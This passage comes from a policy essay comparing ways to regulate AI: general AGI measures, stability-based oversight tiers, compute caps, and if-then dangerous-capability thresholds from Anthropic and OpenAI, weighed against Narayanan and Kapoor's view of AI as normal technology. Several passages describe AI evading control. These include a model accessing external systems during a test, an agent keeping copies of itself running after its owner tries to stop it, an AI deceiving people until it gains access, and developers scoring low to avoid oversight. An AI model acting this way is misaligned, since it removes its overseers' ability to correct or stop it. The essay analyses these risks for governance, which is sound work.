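The repair doesn't help regulators detect dangerous strengths either. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a model against a well-educated adult, so a model that could do original research in virology would score no higher in science than one with a school-level grasp of biology. Fourati's measure gives such a model an even lower score if its memory is poor. A regulator who relied on either measure might conclude that a system was safe because it scored far below AGI.

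In answering this objection, supporters of general measures concede that breadth alone is not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues define separate milestones for AI that could cause a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure, and do not offer their general score as a measure of danger. They also say that some strategically important types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains its skills matters, since strong chemical engineering might come before strong ethical reasoning. They lean towards including dangerous skills in a test of AGI, but admit that a public test could help malicious people train systems in those skills.

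The more thorough reply is to drop the total score, as the ten-faculty framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators give a system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real settings, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

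A profile loses much less information than an average, but it gives a regulator no single number to act on. Using the lowest of the ten percentiles, the obvious rule, could fail badly. With a threshold set at the median, a system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on social cognition would not cross it, however much the system had changed the economy.

Burnell and colleagues also report a shortage of good tests for metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. A manager needs all four abilities. They add that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a complete system in the setting where people will use it, and that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Finding out whether AI can run a business therefore still requires a trial in which it runs one.

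### Stability and oversight tiers

Even a full profile comes from tests at one moment. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that evaluators can therefore mistake a temporary performance for a lasting ability. For example, a model might score 70% on reasoning today but 30% tomorrow, once it has lost the text of today's session. Reynolds thinks of intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a group of traits that occur together because something keeps them together, as shared ancestry and reproduction do for the traits of a species. On this account, evaluators should also check whether a system's abilities survive disturbance.

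Reynolds also objects to giving every domain the same weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related point about the method as a whole: psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but the people who adapt it still choose the weights, and should disclose them. Reynolds suggests weights that run from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. Oddly, memory storage gets only 7%, less than under equal weighting, although a system with no memory is the main example of what equal weighting gets wrong. Applied to GPT-5's published profile, these weights raise its score from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls them illustrative, and most of the correction has to come from three measures of stability, each scored from 0 to 1:

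- Profile stability: whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same after delays, with tools removed or with questions reworded.
- Durable learning: how much of a newly taught item the system retains after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without notes.
- Error decay: how far mistakes fall over about five attempts with minimal feedback.

The combined stability score is the cube root of the product of the scores for profile stability, error decay and durable learning. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on these gets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.55, while an ordinary average would give 0.67.

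Reynolds then ties oversight to the results, using cut-offs meant only as templates. Systems with a capability score above 60% and stability above 0.75 would be in Tier A and face quarterly assessments and transparency reports. Systems above 75% for capability and 0.85 for stability, with good retention after three days, would be in Tier B and face independent safety audits. Systems above 90% and 0.9 that also meet human standards on each stability measure would be in Tier C and face restrictions on deployment.

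Because a system must pass both tests to enter a tier, one with a capability score of 95% and a stability of 0.54 would face no extra oversight. Reynolds wanted to stop developers from inflating their scores with brittle tricks, but a developer who faces audits and restrictions has a reason to score low. A company could stay out of every tier by selling a model with no memory between sessions, and its customers could add the memory themselves. Breadth alone would be a safer trigger for oversight, and stability could perhaps determine which duties follow.

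The deeper disagreement is about what to test. Reynolds would score a system with its aids weakened or removed. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, even though its measured intelligence then depends partly on its harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions. For an agent that runs a company, testing the whole system seems clearly right, because the company's suppliers and staff deal with the agent with its notes and tools in place.

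### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws a much stronger conclusion from a different definition. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls "human-level AI" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the best people. This combination would let AI replace people wholesale. Systems with only one or two of these traits, which he calls "Tool AI", can be very useful, and he wants companies to build more of them.

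Aguirre wants to prevent AGI, so he would not wait for tests to show that it had arrived. He proposes that governments track the computation that AI companies use to train and run models, and set hard caps on both uses. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Weaker or more specialized systems would be exempt from strict liability, and other rules would be stricter for riskier systems.

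In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre separates what governments should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should manage. A prohibition needs a sharp line that officials can check, and governments can draw one by setting a limit on computation. Officials can count AI chips, which are scarce and hard to make. Manufacturers could also build in controls, so that a chip reports its location, connects only to approved chips or stops after a set amount of work unless an authority renews its licence.

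A cap on computation does not fit the definition very closely, however. It limits a system's intelligence and speed but does little to limit its autonomy, which depends on what the owner connects the model to. A modest model with a bank account and a good harness might run a small firm while staying far below any cap meant for superintelligence. Strict liability fits the definition better, since a court could examine how much independence the system had, but it applies only after somebody has been harmed.

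### The order of the milestones

Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed watching for another milestone, beyond most definitions of AGI, which she called a "completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human died suddenly, such a population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

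Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still maintained the power grid, AI would not be self-sufficient, even if it could have learned to do that work. Cotra thinks this makes for a better forecast, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate themselves as soon as they can. The milestone is also directly linked to human extinction, since an AI population that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. But Cotra notes that AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and says safeguards should not wait for self-sufficiency.

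Hendrycks and colleagues define a weaker version, "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Running a business could be a step towards that, because an agent with a profitable shop could pay for its own servers while people still ran the power stations.

The table shows where a system that can run a business falls on each scale. Suleyman, Morris and colleagues, and OpenAI placed such a system themselves, while the other positions are inferences from the definitions.

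| Scheme | Place of AI that runs a business | Order relative to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ACI | The definition of ACI | Well before |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI, though full autonomy suits Virtuoso AGI | At AGI, on many definitions |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 5, the last | Unclear, as the scale does not mark AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No fixed score | Before or after |
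| Reynolds | No fixed tier | Before or after |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, with moderate generality and intelligence | Before |
| Cotra's self-sufficient population | A small part of what the population would need | Before self-sufficiency, with AGI left aside |

Much of the disagreement between Suleyman and OpenAI comes from their choice of examples. Suleyman had in mind a single online shop and a very demanding definition of AGI, while OpenAI's top level could mean running a large company. Both could be right, since an agent that runs a shop for a few months might be only a good Level 3 system on OpenAI's scale.

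OpenAI expected AI to help with invention before it could do the work of an organization, while Suleyman thought science would be harder for AI than business. Events so far fit OpenAI's order better. By November 2026, OpenAI was saying that AI was already speeding up scientific discovery. Shops run by agents were still experiments. At the start of 2026, Cotra argued that AGI had not arrived and gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of what a leading model still could not do. A government that watches only for AI that can run a business might therefore get its warning after AI has begun to change science.

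## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

Supporters of thresholds on dangerous capabilities would identify the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, test new models for each one, and require precautions as soon as a model shows any of them, however badly it does at everything else. They do not want regulators to wait for AGI or for AI that can run a profitable business, because a model with just one of these abilities could do severe harm before either arrives.

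### Definitions that a court could apply

Part of the case is legal. In *A Legal Definition of AI*, Schuett (2019) advised lawmakers not to use even the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law, because no definition of it would work in court. A legal definition has to cover the cases that need regulating and leave out the rest. It also has to give a clear yes or no, make sense to non-experts, rely on facts that officials can easily get, and stay valid for years. Some of these requirements are legally binding. EU law requires legal certainty, and in the United States a criminal statute violates due process if people have to guess at its meaning.

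AGI does no better by these standards, because a judge would have to decide what the vague wording of OpenAI's charter covers. A test would not settle the matter either. Schuett points out that courts cannot run a Turing test in every case, and that most AI researchers rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed one in 2014. Suleyman's $1 million test would take a court months to run.

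Schuett proposes that lawmakers identify a risk, work out which property of a system causes it, and define only that property. It might be how developers built the system, what people use it for or what it can do. Capabilities are fairly easy to define, since a machine either can or cannot move physical objects, for example. But a definition based on that capability alone would cover too much, since both industrial robots and vending machines can move objects. Schuett therefore recommends combining two to four elements. A law on AI managers, for instance, might cover software that runs a company, makes decisions without human involvement and can enter into binding contracts.

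Dangerous capabilities are harder to define than the ability to move objects. Experts could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon, because help is a matter of degree. But they would be disagreeing about one ability, which is a much smaller disagreement than one about general intelligence.

### Compute, capability and risk

A regulator also has to choose what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds on training compute, capability and risk, and recommends a different use for each.

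Compute would serve only as a first filter to choose which models deserve a closer look. A developer can forecast it before training starts, but capabilities are a better guide to danger, so a capability threshold can trigger safeguards or a pause. Regulators ultimately care about risk, meaning how likely and how severe a harm is. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000.

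Estimates of risk from AI are still far too unreliable for a company to base its decisions on them alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using these estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Say that 200 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is:

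200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a year

A regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.05 to this. The total can then rise to 0.07, or 0.00035 for each group, so the capability threshold is a model that makes success 3.5 times as likely. A model that made it ten times as likely would be well over. But if safeguards kept four in five groups from using the model, 40 groups would have the higher chance and 160 the original one:

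40 × 0.001 + 160 × 0.0001 = 0.056

The model would add only 0.036, so the company could release it with those safeguards.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows the starting figures. If each group's chance without AI were really 1 in 1,000, a model that raised it by just a quarter would reach the limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict. A limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

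### If-then commitments

AI companies have put capability thresholds into practice through if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still treats one threshold for chemical and biological weapons largely in this way:

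1. Name the capability. The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. Test for it. Anthropic's staff and outside experts look for evidence of the ability. In 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. It began to require a positive case that a model was well short of the threshold.
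3. State the safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also controls who can get exemptions from them, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model from theft.

A more dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns new kinds of weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic recommends that safeguards at this level hold even against well-staffed attackers.

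An if-then commitment doesn't depend on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report in their review of AGI forecasting that the median on the prediction platform Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who thinks it will never arrive can still agree on what a company should do if its model can help make a weapon.

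### AI research as a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Such a model may not harm anyone directly, but if it speeds up AI development, all the other dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. This second condition is demanding, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet it. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

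Anthropic has a threshold that is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. In July 2026 it clarified that a constant rate of progress would not meet this threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI could therefore be doing much of a company's research without the company reaching the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

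Four months later the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic, in a filing of 10 November, said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A regulator who watched only for profitable AI firms would have had no sign that the threshold had been met.

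Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical capabilities. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* describes the highest level for self-improvement, which OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement about five times as fast as before and keeps this up for several months.

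OpenAI is also trying to build something close to this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system outperforms human researchers, OpenAI will reach a company goal and its own Critical threshold at the same time.

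### What the companies have loosened

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

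The change matters most for AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to show that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to delay its own development until it can make a strong case for safety applies only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

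GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That seems right, but Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise also shows how little a regulator can rely on voluntary commitments when competition is strong. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for that decision.

OpenAI has narrowed its framework as well. In the 2023 version, it tracked persuasion and model autonomy, but neither is among the three categories it tracks now. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company also stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and now decides only whether a risk is "high" or "critical". OpenAI made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research categories, which it studies because they might become dangerous.

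The framework may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

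Anthropic began to move away from autonomy as a threshold earlier. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described justified those safeguards. The current policy counts autonomy only in combination with other factors. The relevant threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people. An agent managing a shop would probably not meet this threshold.

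### Earning money as a dangerous capability

Anthropic does not mention making money in any of its four current thresholds. Running a business is still relevant to this view, because an AI that acted against people's wishes could use money to rent computers, buy equipment or hire people who did not know whom they were working for. One reason Andon Labs gave for testing agents on Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business, is that many scenarios for dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

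A regulator should therefore pay more attention to whether an AI-run business's owner can stop it than to how much it earns. Luna may earn a good profit, but Andon Labs can close the shop. An agent that could open its own accounts, rent servers and keep copies of itself running after its owner tried to stop it would be much more dangerous, even if it earned less. A threshold could combine these abilities, as Schuett recommends, and ordinary business law could cover agents that can only sell things.

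OpenAI's tests for deciding which capabilities to track also support thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, the risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A shop run badly by AI fails at least two of these tests, because the losses are small and the owner can close it. Thousands of AI-run firms might do more lasting damage, but mostly to jobs and competition, which these frameworks were not designed to cover.

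Sarma and colleagues think narrow economic capability may arrive before general autonomy, and that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI on any definition. They also distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed and affecting society, which explains some apparent disagreements. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Similarly, an agent that could pay for its own servers might exist inside one company years before thousands of shops used anything like it. A security agency would need to know about the agent as soon as it existed, before it had any visible effect on the economy. The time between its creation and wide use might also be short, since Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI could help speed up its own deployment.

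### Dangers missing from the list

A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers on it. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, for example, but Sarma and colleagues still name it among the areas where AI short of AGI could pose significant risks. Several moderate abilities might also be dangerous together. An agent fairly good at fraud, hacking and running a business could do a lot of harm without crossing a threshold for any of them.

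Companies have tried to allow for dangers missing from their lists. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives some indirect protection, since very fast progress could bring many unlisted dangers closer. In principle the threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

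Compute thresholds offer a more systematic way to find dangerous capabilities that aren't yet on the list. A regulator can examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute and add any new ones it finds. This partly supports the case for general measures, since they help regulators decide which models to examine. But a general measure can't show which safeguards a model needs.

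### Companies that test themselves

The company that built a model and hopes to sell it usually also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5. The essay adds that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how long "several months" is. An outsider would struggle to show that the company had crossed its own threshold.

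Tests can also go wrong without any dishonesty. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it would be when used by someone determined. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But in February 2026 it said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

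Handing the tests to a government would not immediately solve the problem. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. It recommends starting with broad legal principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee developers' compliance, and making the rules more specific over time.

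METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has tried one form of outside oversight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can evidently reach a different conclusion from the company and publish it. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and its policy lets it choose its own reviewers, as long as they have no financial interest in the company.

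Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a simpler rule that would leave less room for argument. A company would have to halt when an independent body found that a model's "time horizon" had passed two months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time. An outsider could check this figure, but METR bases it largely on software tasks, so a model that could give dangerous advice about a virus in ten minutes might stay well below the limit.

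## The case against regulating by milestones

Suleyman, the designers of general tests and the companies with dangerous-capability thresholds all treat reaching some level of ability as an important moment, though they watch for different abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is a mistake in the case of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

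They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and because it helped to end a war and then changed world politics. They expect AGI to be harder to recognize and its effects to be more gradual. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

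The essay makes three claims, and one could be right while another is wrong. The first is that the economy will change slowly, regardless of what a model can do in a laboratory. The second is that AI does not become uncontrollable at any particular level of capability. The third is that no definition of AGI can identify in advance which system will transform society.

### Why economic change waits on adoption

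The economic claim draws on *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer paper that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the same year for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organization. A capability milestone marks progress in invention, but the economy changes mainly through diffusion.

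In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their model for AI is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first installed electric power. The gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms could only learn how to do this by experimenting.

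Safety concerns slow adoption further. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes can cause serious harm.

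In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) adds that agents' reliability has lagged behind their capability. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case its owner can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, in which case someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

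### More code, but few more releases

Software is a demanding test of the economic claim because programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on AI use with the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

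The increase in work that reached users was much smaller. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. A developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases, or about 22 commits per release instead of 10. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

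They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering it to users, and estimates that writing was only about a third of the work to begin with. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard production formula with this elasticity shows how severe the limit can be. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight for the sake of illustration:

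Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. But if AI could also take over the human part, so that both A and H rose to 2.8, output would rise to 2.8.

The study is good evidence that a large gain in capability can produce a much smaller gain in output, but weaker evidence that the full effect will take decades. A 30% rise in releases is substantial for such new tools, and the bottleneck would ease if agents that write code also learned to make decisions and deliver software.

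Other evidence points towards faster adoption. In December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, faster than operators could guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow diffusion in this kind of high-stakes work. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect much faster change dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with slow diffusion.

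### Capability and power

The claim about risk depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system can do the tasks it is given. Power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on the tools, money and authority that people grant it. Luna, for example, has power over a shop only because Andon Labs put it in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AI risk often blur what a system can do with what people let it do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by permissions, such as ordering materials and directing humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising. They would prevent a loss of control by limiting how much power capable systems get, whereas many safety researchers try to ensure that even very powerful systems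 share human aims.

This makes deployment the natural place to regulate. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement from a fraud, because the difference lies in what the sender does next. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. A regulator can likewise limit what an AI shopkeeper may do without deciding how intelligent it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper recommends measures between approving every action and leaving the system alone, including audits, real-time monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. For example, a shop's owner might let an agent reorder stock without approval but require a person to sign any lease.

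The distinction is sound, but it does not show that people will withhold power from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. But as agents become more reliable, owners will have less reason to supervise them. A company might then give an agent more authority because it has become more capable.

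A capable AI system can also gain power that nobody meant to grant it. An agent skilled at hacking might break into systems outside its permissions, and one skilled at deception might behave well until it had more access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, and that developers can detect deception by using AI and by inspecting a model's internal workings. These defences would have to improve along with the models, so a regulator overseeing deployment would still need to know what the models can do.

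### A label that fits only in hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by what they measure: a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects. No laboratory test can establish such effects. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Internal workings are hard to observe, and Narayanan and Kapoor set them aside. Behaviour is easier to test, but developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it useful. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but that was little evidence of whether it could practise law.

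This is a strong objection to using AGI as a legal trigger. It is much weaker against a threshold for one dangerous capability, because a test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon doesn't have to predict the future of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think at least one capability other than AGI is worth watching for. They want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and accept in AI Snake Oil that it could cause some sudden effects.

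Judged by the standard of the atomic bomb, AI that can run a business is a better milestone than AGI because officials could examine a firm's accounts, but one profitable shop would change very little by itself. A trial in a real market is also closer than an exam to the evidence these critics want. Narayanan describes his team's evaluation, which required agents to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. Repeated trials of AI-run shops would extend the same idea from one project to a continuing business.

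### Regulating uses and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate uses of AI sector by sector. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. But a list of risky sectors can be too crude, because an insurer might use AI to refuse claims or to read scanned forms, and the same duties would make little sense for both.

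They also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they propose, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. Others are a gamble, such as making powerful models widely available, which would help defenders and increase competition but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing these riskier measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

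They treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research into how attackers actually use AI, and to track how intensively people use it as well as how many have tried it. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. A regulator could do the same for AI managers by recording what share of sales they handle and how often people overrule them.

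The authors oppose most attempts to prevent the spread of powerful models. They think restrictions would delay it only briefly, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) supported "extraordinary" government action on AI's dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what others might do, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

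They admit that their alternative, resilience, is difficult too. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and software firms to act together, and they think the American federal government is poor at organizing this. The government has so far done little even about the measures both sides agree on. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization, STABL, and still called resilience the most neglected defence. A milestone might help by giving governments a deadline for work they would otherwise keep postponing.

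### Harms that need no wide adoption

The slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection against an attacker. A criminal group doesn't have to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory before it uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their reply to Thompson. They argue instead that the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well defenders prepare.

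They are fairly optimistic about preparation. Software that finds security flaws at superhuman scale has been free to download for years, and defenders put it to good use. An attacker who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies.

But preparation takes time, so it matters when a capability arrives. If a hospital needs six months to secure its systems, it benefits from knowing that a model with new hacking abilities is three months from release. The paper accepts that evaluating models before release could give defenders such time, if done well. Capability tests are therefore compatible with resilience, and a regulator who relied only on business adoption figures would miss the danger.

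### Capabilities used inside AI companies

An AI company can also use a new capability itself before selling it. It doesn't need to persuade customers first, and the people who built the system can adapt their own work to it. If the capability is AI research, the company might make rapid progress while surveys of the wider economy show nothing unusual.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits to apply, including the cost of computing and the need for real-world data. They also say that faster invention would not by itself speed up diffusion. In his July keynote, Narayanan predicted that self-improvement would help most where success is easy to check, such as a model's speed, and least where it is hard to check, such as creativity. Kapoor and colleagues later reported that expert reviewers had rejected research papers written by leading AI agents on open-ended problems.

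Anthropic nonetheless said in its filing of 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI research. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress, and AI can speed up research without writing a good paper on its own. But the two measures can give very different results. Regulators could keep their focus on deployment and still cover internal use by treating a company's use of a model in its own research as a deployment.

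### New firms instead of old ones

Much of the adoption argument is about how hard it is to change existing organizations. An agent that can run a business might avoid this difficulty by starting a new one, with no old layout to redesign and no staff to retrain. If one arrangement worked, its owner could copy it many times. In the production formula, AI would also supply the human part, so the 26% ceiling would no longer apply.

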